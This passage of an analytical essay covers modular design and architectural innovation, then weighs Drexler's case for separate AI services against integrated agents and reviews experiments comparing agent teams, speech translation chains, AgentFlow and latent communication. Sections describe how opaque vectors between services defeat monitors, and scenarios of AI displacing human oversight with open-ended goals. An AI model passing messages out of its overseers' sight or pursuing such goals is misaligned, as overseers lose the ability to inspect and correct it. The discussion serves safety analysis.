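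This suggests that even if separate suppliers share a goal, or have contracts that pay them according to how well the whole product works, somebody still has to be able to test changes to several suppliers' parts together. The systems integrators in lithography and aircraft engines could arrange such tests, but a bicycle maker that simply bought compatible parts had less reason to.

### Dividing for a while

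Division can also help a firm escape a poor design. Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, simulated firms whose market had just changed. Some made every decision centrally, some left decisions to two independent divisions, and some began with independent divisions and later reintegrated them. When a firm's activities affected each other widely, the firms that divided temporarily did best in the long run, while neither central control nor permanent division led to high performance.

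Suppose the fan's blade and motor each contribute 3 to its original value of 6, and belong to two divisions of one company. The new blade would raise the blade's contribution to 4 but cut the motor's to 0. A central manager would reject it because the fan's total value would drop to 4. An independent blade division that cares only about its own results adopts it. The motor division then finds that a new motor would raise its contribution from 0 to 5, and adopts that. The company ends up with a fan worth 9 because the blade division ignored the harm to the motor division.

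With slightly different numbers, the company would have stayed at 4. If there are many links, independent divisions can keep disrupting each other, as Ethiraj and Levinthal's 30 teams did. Reintegration stops this and lets managers make the remaining improvements with the whole company in mind. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006) describe the general problem as a balance between searching widely enough to avoid settling too soon and holding on to a good set of choices once the firm finds one.

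Reintegration is much easier for a divided firm than for a divided industry, where nobody has the authority to combine separate suppliers. Even inside a firm, it can go wrong for reasons unrelated to search, such as the conflicts between IBM's personal computer division and the company's older businesses.

### What engineers learn from modular work

Simulated teams don't learn how their product works, so their later guesses are no better informed than their first. Real engineers do learn, and Pil and Cohen argue in *Modularity* (2006) that modular design helps them. A team that works on one function with fixed interfaces has fewer alternatives to consider. It can also trust its results more, because other teams' changes don't affect them, and what it learns remains useful in the next generation of the product. It can try a radically new technology at low risk, since a failure stays inside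 the module.

Brusoni and colleagues, for example, describe Rolls-Royce's three-shaft aircraft engine as more modular than its competitors' two-shaft engines, because each of its three compressors has its own turbine and can run at its best speed. Rolls-Royce increased the thrust of this architecture from 42,000 to 115,000 pounds. A family of two-shaft engines from Pratt & Whitney reached only 56,000 pounds and one from General Electric only 64,500, and both companies had to develop new families to go further.

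Most of these advantages concern improving modules, which Henderson and Clark also expected established firms to do well. Pil and Cohen accept that a modular architecture commits a firm to its interfaces for a long time. For instance, a notebook computer maker can fairly easily improve the display's resolution within its module, but changing the display's size that way is harder.

Pil and Cohen depart further from Henderson and Clark by arguing that a firm gains broad knowledge of the whole system when it designs a modular architecture. If so, modular firms might be better prepared for a new architecture. But this applies to the firm that chooses the interfaces, since a supplier that receives a finished specification doesn't gain the same knowledge. Pil and Cohen also warn that modular products are easier for rivals to copy. They set out eight propositions about these effects but don't test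 them with data, so their argument is best read as a list of things the simulations leave out.

### Card games and joint routines

Laboratory experiments can show whether real people keep a shared way of working after it stops being the best one. Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan at the University of Michigan created a two-player card game that economists have used to study this. Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated their experiment with many pairs while a computer recorded every move.

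The game, Target the Two, uses the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card, and the others lie on the board, one of them in a target space. The players work together to get the 2 of hearts into the target. One player may swap a card into the target only if it has the same color as the card already there, and the other only if it has the same number.

Suppose the target holds the 4 of clubs. The players can reach the goal in two ways:

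| | Color player puts in | Number player puts in | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Through the red 4** | 2 of hearts | 4 of hearts | Number player |
| **Through the black 2** | 2 of clubs | 2 of hearts | Color player |

Which way is quicker depends on where the cards are, but neither player can switch alone. If only the number player switches, both will be looking for the 2 of hearts, and if only the color player switches, neither will. The players are in much the same position as the two fan companies, although they share a goal and can see the result.

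Narduzzo and Egidi (1996), in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, used the game to test whether early experience has a lasting effect. They gave some pairs practice deals that favored one way of playing and other pairs deals that favored the other, then gave everyone the same deals. Pairs tended to keep playing the way they had learned first, even on deals where the other way was better. Bonini and Egidi (1999) likewise list repetition, automatic reactions and inferior results among the features of such joint routines, and ask how a trap in one person's thinking is related to one that holds the whole organization.

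It is hard to separate habit from conflicting interests in the histories of IBM and Kodak. The card players in these experiments win or lose together and have no old business to protect, so some of the persistence must come from habit or from the difficulty of coordinating a switch.

Sticking with the routine may still have been fairly sensible. A bad choice of routine adds only a few moves for a pair, and reconsidering every deal can take more effort than making those moves. A company that is losing its market has a much stronger reason to reconsider, and more time to do so. The players also had an easier task than Kasper's or GCA's engineers, because the rules of the game stayed the same and both ways of playing were available from the start. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that people hold on to joint routines, but they don't test whether people would notice that the links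 themselves had changed.

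## The dispute over whether separate AI services would be overtaken

In Marengo and Dosi's model, competent specialists could miss an integrated design indefinitely because none of them controlled enough of the product to reach it. AI developers might have the same problem if they divide their work in a similar way. Writers on advanced AI had long pictured a single mind-like agent that pursues its own goals and makes itself more capable. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that a collection of separate AI services could do everything useful that such an agent could do. Critics replied that separate services would lose to a more integrated system.

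### Services that develop other services

An AI translation service could draw on broad knowledge of engineering, history and science and still only translate the text it receives. Making it better at translation would not give it a larger task.

A collection of such services would still have gaps. Drexler answers that developing a service is itself a series of tasks: working out what users want, designing and training a system, testing it, putting it into use and improving it in response to feedback. As AI takes over more of these steps, the collection can add a service for almost any task people bring to it. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, and treats "comprehensive" as equivalent to "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

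The collection also needs a way to send each task to a suitable service. Drexler suggests that a neural network could learn to represent tasks and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that each task lies close to the services that can perform it. A common measure of closeness between a task *q* and a service *k* is cosine similarity:

(*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|).

Suppose the task's vector is (0.6, 0.8). A service at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and is a good match, while one at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers, but one search method that Drexler cites could already find the 100 closest of ten million vectors in milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a service that develops new ones, which takes more resources the first time.

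Drexler expects separate AI services to be competitive because buyers want specific tasks done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and don't need an agent with its own goals for that. He also thinks specialization has lasting advantages. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering separately because most of what a chemist knows doesn't depend on what an accountant knows. Merging the daily work of these fields would bring little benefit even if one mind could master all three.

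His technical example is a translation network containing thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts specialized during training, although nobody had assigned them specialties. This is good evidence that dividing labor helps an AI system, but poor evidence for building the parts separately, because the experts learned their specialties inside one system while it trained on one task.

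The safety case for separate AI services depends on clear channels between them. Developers can test each service by itself, restrict the information it receives, limit what it remembers and have rival services check its work. As long as developers can control and inspect what passes between services, they don't have to understand how each one works inside.

Drexler argues that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do more than comprehensive services has either misunderstood the proposal or doubts that it is feasible. This is true by definition, because the services include one that builds AGI agents, but that also makes the claim less informative. The dispute depends on whether developers would keep the boundaries between services after somebody found a better design without them.

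### Premises of the blindness argument

For Henderson and Clark's theory to apply to AI services, an argument would need roughly these premises:

1. Services exchange requests and results through stable interfaces.
2. Some large gains require changes to several services at once.
3. The builders of each service judge it by a separate measure.
4. Nobody inside the ecosystem has both the knowledge and the incentive to redesign the whole.
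5. Somebody outside it does.

The first four premises suggest that the ecosystem would miss the better design, and the fifth is that a rival would build it. If no rival did, the services could keep an inferior design for years without being overtaken.

Premise 2 is essential because if the best version of each service doesn't depend on the others, separate builders lose nothing. Premise 3 matters less than it seems, since both fan companies judged changes by their effect on the whole fan and still got stuck.

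The routines that Henderson and Clark described have plausible counterparts in AI. This mapping is an inference and does not come from their paper:

| In the firm | Among AI services | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Communication channels | Protocols, which fix the form of requests and results | Information that the protocol has no place for |
| Information filters | Benchmarks, the standard tests of each service | A change that helps only another service |
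| Problem-solving strategies | Standard workflows, such as plan, carry out, check | A method that doesn't need those steps |

Drexler gives the example of a system that takes spoken requests, with one component to recognize the speech and another to interpret its meaning. If the recognizer sends only plain text, the interpreter gets no information about tone of voice and can't distinguish a sincere "great" from a sarcastic one. The recognizer's builders measure it by how many words it gets right, so they have no reason to make it report tone. The interpreter's builders have never received tone information, so they have no reason to train a system to use it. If either group changed its service alone, it would do extra work for no gain. An integrated system trained directly on sound could learn to use tone without anyone planning for it.

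The comparison between firms and AI services is weakest where Henderson and Clark's theory depends on unwritten assumptions. Developers write down software protocols and benchmarks, and anyone who suspects one is flawed can change it and rerun the test. That should make system-level redesigns harder to miss, but some could still go unnoticed because written specifications can be incomplete, as Pratt & Whitney's requirements document was.

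Premise 4 is also doubtful. Drexler's proposal separates services by function, but they could all belong to one company. One participant in a later discussion recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine all of them on a single floor of the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind's management could then order a redesign, as management could in a divided firm.

The services that develop other services could also look for a system-level redesign. Drexler envisions research systems that search through architectures, training methods and data. A system told to improve the speech recognizer would probably keep the text interface, while one told to improve the whole assistant might remove it. So if such redesigns are missed, it may be largely because whoever decides what the development services should improve overlooks them.

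Drexler's main critics argue that separate AI services would lose to an integrated system. They do not claim that the builders of those services would fail to foresee this, and the services could lose even if everyone did foresee it. Some of the critics also argue that the winner would be a unified agent with long-term goals. Evidence for any one of these three claims does not necessarily support the others.

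### How closely tasks depend on each other

Drexler's main objection to premise 2 is that most tasks have little to do with each other. In correspondence with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, he listed fields such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning, and said they probably had few direct links. He attributed this to the tasks themselves, not to human limitations. Shah suspected that human limitations did explain the lack of links, but admitted he had no further argument.

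Drexler is probably right about ancient Greek and celestial mechanics, but sparse links don't refute premise 2. With 1,000 services, there are 499,500 pairs. If only one pair in a thousand had an important link, joint redesign might still help in about 500 places. Shimano changed its whole industry by redesigning only four bicycle parts together.

One reader of the exchange suggested training one network to play Mario and another to translate Greek, connecting their internal layers, and seeing whether further training strengthened the connections. A better test would measure whether the connected networks performed better than an unconnected pair of the same total size, since extra connections can help simply by making a network larger. It would also use closely related tasks, because the two sides disagree most about those.

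In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) uses the writing of those comments as an example of a task that is hard to divide. Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. This impression came from conversations and reading, drew on broad background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could hold this impression while another wrote the essay.

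This fairly describes what such work feels like, but an impression is weak evidence about how a machine would have to do it. Ngo claims, more carefully, that an AGI may well have modules, but that people are not clever enough to specify the best ones. Developers who insist on parts and interfaces that humans can understand will therefore lose to those who find them through training. Ngo adds that if "service" could mean any part that does useful computation, each lobe of the human brain would count as one, and the word would no longer be informative about safety.

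Ngo also argues that services will tend to merge because people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. Drexler's example of the benefits of specialization partly supports this. A driving system may rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, but children often chase balls on playgrounds, so the system would do better to use a model of human behavior trained on a wider range of situations. Drexler concludes that many services should share one well-trained component. But as more services rely on the same component, and it does more of their work, the collection begins to resemble the unified system that Ngo expects.

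### Shah's moving frontier

Shah accepted that services would come first, because structured systems are available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected an opaque, well-integrated system to eventually do better on any particular task, given enough computing power, data and model capacity. Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes Shah's evidence from deep learning. Training one system on the whole task had beaten more structured methods in computer vision and language processing, and robotics seemed to be heading the same way.

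Shah's claim applies only to performance on tasks like those in the training data, and he agreed that a structured system would cope better with unfamiliar ones. He also didn't specify the resources required, so a structured system's success on some task today doesn't refute his claim.

Two years later he restated the view, arguing that harder tasks need more resources before integration becomes worthwhile. At any time, structured systems would therefore perform the most complex tasks that AI can do, while integrated systems took over the simpler ones. As resources grew, developers would replace structured systems with integrated ones, one by one, and build new structured systems for still harder tasks. He expected this to continue until AI was a little beyond human level, and made no prediction after that.

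Suppose integration wins on an easy task once resources reach 10 units, on a moderate task at 100, and on a hard task at 1,000. The better choice would then be:

| Resources | Easy task | Moderate task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Services | Services | Services |
| 50 | Integrated | Services | Services |
| 500 | Integrated | Integrated | Services |

If Shah is right, a company with 50 units is correct to use separate services for the moderate task, and switching later would not show that it had been blind to the integrated design. Developers would show that blindness if they kept their separate services well after an integrated system had become better and affordable. Shah's view also predicts that structured systems will always be prominent among the most advanced applications, so their prominence can't settle whether Shah or Drexler is right.

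Drexler had anticipated the point about training on the whole task, which engineers call end-to-end training. A general system would have to hold conversations, drive cars, do AI research and much else. These tasks have different inputs, outputs and measures of success, so there is no single end-to-end path to train. He would expect developers to train many such paths and reuse the parts that several of them share.

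This is a good objection to one training run for everything, but Shah's claim was about one task at a time. An assistant that listens, interprets and answers has a single path from sound to response, and premise 2 requires only that some cases be like that.

Drexler's stronger reply is that services don't have to communicate in ways people can read. He writes in his report that components can be "distinct, yet deeply integrated". He told Shah that services could exchange opaque vectors, and that developers could jointly tune services that often work together. The speech recognizer could then send the interpreter a vector that includes tone. Drexler also argued that any mechanism that integrates abilities inside a single agent should work between services too.

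Another reader described how this might work. Suppose a language service supplies a text classifier, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator. Let *θ* stand for the language service's adjustable numbers, *φ<sub>i</sub>* for those of user *i*, and *L<sub>i</sub>* for that user's errors. Separate development would fix *θ* first and then let each user minimize its own *L<sub>i</sub>*. Joint training would adjust everything to minimize the total:

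*L*₁(*θ*, *φ*₁) + *L*₂(*θ*, *φ*₂) + *L*₃(*θ*, *φ*₃).

The users' errors now change the language service itself. Developers could train some groups of services this way and keep others separate, so there is a range between fully separate services and one integrated system. Shah broadly agreed.

Joint training answers the claim that services would be overtaken, but it gives up premise 1. The services stay competitive because their interfaces are no longer fixed. Joint training also requires someone who can train several services together. A company that owns them all can do this easily, but separate companies would have to share data, errors and perhaps the models themselves, which they may refuse to do.

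### The loss of transparency

Shah's main concern about this reply was that deeper integration would make the services harder to inspect. A person or a monitoring program can read any text the recognizer sends to the interpreter. With a learned vector, they can see that a message passed but may not know what it meant. As the services train together more, their shared representation becomes better suited to them and less like anything a person would recognize.

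Much of the proposal's safety depends on those readable boundaries. Developers are supposed to infer what knowledge a service could have from the information it has received, and to notice when it calls another service for no good reason. Both are harder when the messages between services are opaque. Joint training may also give a service information about another service's task that nobody meant it to have.

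Ngo describes a related trade-off in how powerful each service should be. Powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weak ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Drexler answers that people can follow a system's functions even when its components are opaque. Developers of jointly tuned services would still know which ones exchange messages, and could still restrict their memory, inputs and permissions. This is reasonable, and it means integration need not remove every safeguard. But Drexler can't assume that the same system would have both the full competitive benefit of deep integration and the full safety benefit of clear interfaces. Experiments are needed to find out how much transparency developers lose for a given competitive gain.

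### Making and buying

Hanson, an economist, compares the dispute to an old one about firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, and many people found that plausible, but Hanson says most scholars now disagree. Companies tend to make something themselves when it needs tight coordination with their central decisions, or when a useful contract with a supplier is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms are usually more efficient.

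Hanson treats a large AI service as a "lump" of tasks that would be hard to separate. In his view, Drexler and his critics agree that the inside of a service is harder to see and control than its interfaces, but disagree about how large the lumps will be. He expects future systems of much wider scope to need plenty of internal structure, and notes that even the best machine learning systems of the time had a lot of it. He also thinks critics make a beginner's mistake in underestimating how hard it is to build large, unstructured software.

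The comparison suggests that services should merge when they need tight coordination that is hard to specify in a contract. The recognizer and the interpreter meet this test, since it would be hard to write a contract covering every useful feature of a voice. A chemistry service and a travel service could stay separate. This fits Ernst's finding that chip companies had trouble coordinating through the market once they could no longer write down how their parts interacted.

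But the rule only describes which boundaries are efficient. Firms may not find them, and in Brusoni and colleagues' simulations, competition favored firms that divided their work too finely. The size of a firm is also different from the size of an AI system, since one company can run hundreds of separate services and many companies can build products on the same model.

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Drexler's report on his blog, was less convinced than Hanson that experience with software would carry over. As Hanson quotes him, McCluskey agreed that modularity normally makes software easier to develop but thought it mattered less for machine learning. He proposed self-driving cars as a test. A car's driving software should contain more than ten independently trained machine learning modules if Drexler was right, and fewer than ten if he was wrong. McCluskey looked briefly for the answer but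 didn't find it. The threshold is arbitrary, but this is one of the few predictions in the dispute that someone made before knowing the result.

McCluskey also considered a project to cure cancer. Under Drexler's approach, people would divide the goal into narrower ones and check each, which might delay a cure by hours or perhaps months compared with an agent working alone. McCluskey expected most people to accept that delay for safety. That seems right for cancer research, but a trading firm might lose its business to a competitor that was a second faster.

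### What foundation models changed

Drexler published his report one month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Developers have since built most language services on foundation models, large models that they train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued that this shift required a major update to Drexler's proposal, though perhaps not to its core.

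Barnett's reasoning was about cost. Suppose it takes $1 trillion to train a system from scratch for each task. Alternatively, a company can spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion to adapt it to each task. For *n* tasks, the costs in billions of dollars are

1,000*n* for separate systems, and 999 + *n* for adapted ones.

Separate systems and adapted ones cost the same for one task. For 100 tasks, separate systems cost $100 trillion and adapted ones about $1.1 trillion. The figures are invented, but they show why builders of narrow systems might lose even if their interfaces hid nothing from them, because they would pay for the same general knowledge each time they built a system.

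Barnett concluded that only a few companies would develop the leading models. He still expected specialized versions, because a small model is cheaper to run. A company might pay for a very general model to do a chief executive's work and use a much smaller one for translation.

One critic replied that even this gave Drexler too much credit. The critic argued that copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had the same training and much the same values, and that the industry had three big laboratories with three big models instead of a market of services that could be combined. Barnett answered that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and that its copies did not work together toward long-term goals. Both had a point, since the model had become more unified inside than the 2019 report led readers to expect, but companies were still selling it as a service.

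Drexler conceded part of this in 2023. He had argued that AGI would be more complex to build than a set of services, because it would have to fit every ability into one agent. He wrote that large language models undercut that argument significantly but not decisively. He pointed out that developers still adapted general models to particular roles and combined them with other models and tools.

Drexler is more confident in his later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he holds that systems with multiple components have become dominant and that coordinating them has become central. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services. Drexler deserves that credit, but Shah and Ngo also expected services to come first, and they differ from him on what happens later.

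Other recent work gives reasons why combinations might last. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that a group of AI agents can get around the limits of any one of them, such as how much text it can consider at once, what data it trained on or which tools it can use. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, derive mathematically that systems of cooperating agents can learn from exponentially fewer examples than a single model and generalize better. Their derivations cover systems that route each task to a specialist and networks in which agents pass work forward without looping back. The results therefore apply best to problems that divide in this way, and whether problems do so is the point in dispute. Liao and colleagues also note that most AI research still centers on single models.

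The components of these newer systems are often general models. Foundation models replaced many narrow services, and developers then divided larger jobs among several copies or versions of these models. This is close to Shah's frontier, although it would also fit Drexler's view if the larger jobs stay divided.

### Integration and long-term goals

An integrated system, such as the voice assistant that learns to use tone, could outperform separate services and still have no goals beyond its task. Shah and Drexler may not disagree much about this. Shah thought it reasonable to predict that well-integrated systems would specialize in bounded tasks and not search widely for long-term plans, though he still worried that training might produce hidden goals.

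Ngo was more doubtful. Someone has to combine the services to perform new tasks, and an AI that did this well would need a broad understanding of the world. It might also have to plan and monitor projects over very long periods. If a human chief executive could no longer improve on the AI's advice, competition would push the company to remove the human. The owners might then give the AI an open-ended goal, such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

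In Ngo's scenario, people could connect the separate services to a planner and create something much like an agent, even if the services were well designed and had not lost to any competitor. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pressed this point by asking why someone couldn't link a planning service to one that carries out plans, and give both Internet access. Shah replied that nobody would have trained this combination as a whole toward a long-term goal, and that people could still inspect the plans before anyone acted on them. He admitted that this did not clearly solve any major problem, since a builder in a hurry could leave out the inspection.

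Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behavior. Services could therefore become dangerous while remaining separate, and an integrated system that replaced them would not necessarily be an agent.

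## Experiments comparing divided and integrated AI systems

When Shah and Drexler argued about separate services in 2019, they relied mostly on general trends in deep learning. Since then, researchers have built divided and more integrated versions of AI systems and compared their performance. These experiments can show whether integrating across a boundary between components improves performance, but not whether the builders of separate services would notice the better design, because the researchers knew about both designs from the start.

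Ideally, such a comparison would hold the underlying models, the training data and the computing budget fixed. Few experiments manage all three.

### One agent or several

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using the result of each action, such as a web search, to choose the next one. Several agents can share a task, but each sees only part of the work and has to learn about the rest from messages.

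Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every design the same tools and prompts. In the first kind, a coordinator assigned work to the other agents and checked it. In the second, the agents debated until they agreed. The third had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents. In the fourth, the agents worked alone and the system joined their answers.

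These are the success rates for a single agent and for a team with a coordinator, averaged over the models:

| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
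| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The debating team did best on web research and office tasks, where it beat the single agent by 9% and 6%. The team whose agents worked separately did worst at crafting, where its success rate was 70% below the single agent's. Across all tasks and kinds of team, teams performed 0.3% worse than the single agent on average, so neither design was better in general.

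Financial analysis, at one extreme, divides into parts that hardly depend on each other. One agent could study news and regulation, another a company's filings and a third its operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. Crafting is at the other extreme because it is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

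Kim and colleagues gave the two tasks almost the same complexity score, 0.41 for financial analysis and 0.42 for crafting, so complexity alone can't explain the opposite results. A better explanation is how much the steps in each task depend on each other. But the crafting result also reflects a poor division of the work, similar to that in the firms with too many teams in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, so it doesn't show that every possible team would fail.

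The teams may have used more tokens (words or fragments of words) than the single agent. Kim and colleagues report that they matched the designs at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they also report that the single agent and the team with a coordinator had almost the same overall success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, while the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. That is possible only if the team used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the matching left out the messages between agents. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses are stronger evidence against them, and some of their gain in financial analysis may have come from the extra tokens.

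Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each of the software and command-line benchmarks, so a typical success rate for one model and design has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

They conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, and call this their most robust finding. Their averages fit this threshold only loosely. A single agent completed 63% of the office tasks, yet the debating team did slightly better. On the command-line tasks, the team with a coordinator did much worse than a single agent, even though the single agent completed only 34% of them.

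The conclusion is also stronger than the statistics support. The finding that designs generally do well on tasks that a single agent does well holds up in the strictest reported test, which accounts for there being only six benchmarks. The estimate that represents the threshold, which measures how the effect of team size changes with the single agent's success rate, does not hold up in that test. The threshold might still be real, since a team has little to improve on a task that one agent nearly always completes, but the 45% figure shouldn't be given much weight.

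An ecosystem of separate suppliers would also combine different models. In a preliminary test on web research, Kim and colleagues tried 13 teams that mixed models of different strengths or from different companies. Mixed teams with a coordinator averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed debating teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member.

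More recent work on teams of agents that build web applications is less informative about this question. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. Total use kept rising as teams grew, so eight agents still used more tokens than seven. The measure shows the team size at which coordination starts to raise token use per agent, but not whether eight agents produce better software than one agent with the same total budget.

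The single agent in these experiments is integrated only in that it keeps the whole task in one memory. It uses the same general model as the teams, and nobody trained it on the whole task. The experiments therefore test how to divide work among models that are already trained, not whether training across the boundaries between parts of the task would help.

### Speech translation

Speech translation is closer to the voice assistant discussed earlier. In a chained system, one model transcribes the speech and another translates the transcript. An integrated speech model passes numbers derived from the sound directly into a language model, without first reducing the speech to plain text.

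*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 chains, six integrated speech models and four older systems that translate speech without a large language model. The tests covered 13 language pairs, and conditions such as background noise, regional accents and stuttering. All the main systems had fewer than 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the study mostly leaves out the largest commercial systems.

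The chains were the most reliable overall. Most integrated models did worse, although the two best, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat the chains on several tests. Native speakers also rated a sample of translations from one leading system of each kind. The chain averaged 81.7 out of 100 and the integrated model 80.4, but which one scored higher varied by language pair.

These systems differ in much more than whether they have a boundary. A chain may win because it contains a better language model. Papi and colleagues therefore also compared Qwen3-Omni with chains that used a language model from the same family, Qwen3. The scores are automated estimates of translation quality, and the last column names the speech recognizer in the best chain:

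| Test | Integrated model | Best chain | Recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 93.1 | Canary |
| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | Whisper |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 88.3 | Seamless |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 84.8 | Seamless |
| EuroParl-ST, from English | 91.8 | 91.7 | Canary |
| EuroParl-ST, into English | 87.4 | 87.9 | Canary |
| WMT, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | Whisper |

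The integrated model leads on five of the seven tests, but by less than two points each time. Human judges agree with the score about 90% of the time when the gap is two points. So removing the boundary seems to help a little when the two systems use similar language models.

The table favors the chains because it uses the recognizer that turned out best on each test. The chain with Whisper does worse than the integrated model on all seven. But the choice of recognizers is also an advantage of a divided system, since a company that knows what kind of speech it will receive can pick one to suit it without training anything. Building Qwen3-Omni required additional training to connect speech to the language model, and the comparison doesn't control for that training or for differences in training data.

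Noisy recordings show the effect of the boundary more clearly. Nearly all of the integrated models handled noise at least as well as the chains. Papi and colleagues inspected the chains' errors and found that the recognizers often invented words. The language model had no access to the sound, so it passed these errors on or made them worse. Improving the translator alone would not fix this loss at the interface.

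On emotional speech, the chains did better than every integrated model except Qwen3-Omni, even though an integrated model can detect tone and a chain's translator can't. A richer link evidently doesn't help much if the model hasn't learned to use it. Detecting tone may also have had little effect on the scores, because the test graded written translations, and a translator can often render an angry sentence correctly without any information about the speaker's tone.

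### Training one part on the success of the whole

Drexler expected developers to tune services together when useful, without merging them. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a limited version of this with a system called AgentFlow.

AgentFlow has four modules. A planner chooses the next subgoal and a tool, an executor runs the tool, and a verifier checks the result and decides whether the system has enough information to stop. A generator then writes the answer. All four start as copies of the same model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and they share a record of what has happened so far.

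Li and colleagues trained only the planner. They had the whole system attempt each training question eight times, and a language model judged whether each final answer was right (*r* = 1) or wrong (*r* = 0). Every decision the planner made during an attempt then received the same credit:

*A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*).

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each decision in a successful attempt gets a credit of about 1.7 and each decision in a failed one gets about −0.6. Training makes decisions with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. Nobody has to identify which decision caused the success, and the planner never receives a separate grade for how good its plans look.

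Li and colleagues compared four planners and left the other modules unchanged. The averages cover six benchmarks of search, mathematics and general assistance:

| Planner | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5 | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 trained to imitate GPT-4o's planning | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on the success of the whole system | 55.7% |

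A small planner fitted to the other modules outperformed a much larger one that was not. This is good evidence that a component's value depends on the system around it, and that developers who bought the best available planner would have missed most of the gain.

The failed imitation is harder to interpret. Training a planner to imitate a stronger one made the system much worse, as one would fear if separate suppliers judged their parts by separate measures. But copying another model's decisions word by word is a crude way to train a planner, and it gave the planner little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A supplier with a good separate measure of planning might do much better.

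Training also changed which tools the planner used. On medical questions, the share of tool calls that went to Google fell from 66% to 11%, while the share that went to Wikipedia rose from 0% to 60%. The designers had supplied both tools but had not told the planner to make this switch. Training on the whole task can therefore produce a better workflow without anyone identifying it first.

AgentFlow also beat single models of about the same size that other researchers had trained to use tools. It averaged 57.3% on search questions against 39.0% for the best of these models, 51.5% against 37.0% in mathematics, and 63.5% against 59.4% in science. On this evidence, a divided system can do better than an integrated one even when both are trained.

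The comparison with single models is much less controlled than the one between planners. The single models had different training data and tools, and AgentFlow calls several models at each step. Even with an untrained planner, AgentFlow scored 47.2% on search, well above the best single model, so some of its lead probably comes from the tools and extra calls. In mathematics and science, the untrained version was behind the best single model, and training put it ahead.

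AgentFlow falls short of full joint training because it trains only the planner. This is like letting the fan's blade company test every new blade on the complete fan while the motor stays the same. This training can make the planner fit the existing modules very well, but it can't find a design that requires a new planner and a new verifier at the same time.

### Replacing text with internal states

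Another kind of experiment keeps the models the same and changes only how they communicate, which is close to a pure architectural innovation.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it transforms through many layers. The list from the last layer, called the hidden state, determines how likely each possible next token is. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text records the token picked, but little else from the hidden state. The model also keeps a cache of intermediate numbers from every layer so it doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens.

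When two agents communicate in text, the first has to reduce its internal state to words and the second has to build a new internal state from them. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removed this step with a method called LatentMAS:

1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions, and computes a hidden state *h* as usual.
2. It doesn't pick a token. A fixed matrix *W* converts the hidden state into the form the model expects as input, *e* = *hW*, and the agent uses *e* as its next input.
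3. The agent repeats this for a set number of steps. Accuracy was highest at about 40 to 80.
4. The system copies the agent's cache, layer by layer, into the next agent, which continues from there as if it had done the earlier work itself.
5. Only the last agent writes an answer in words.

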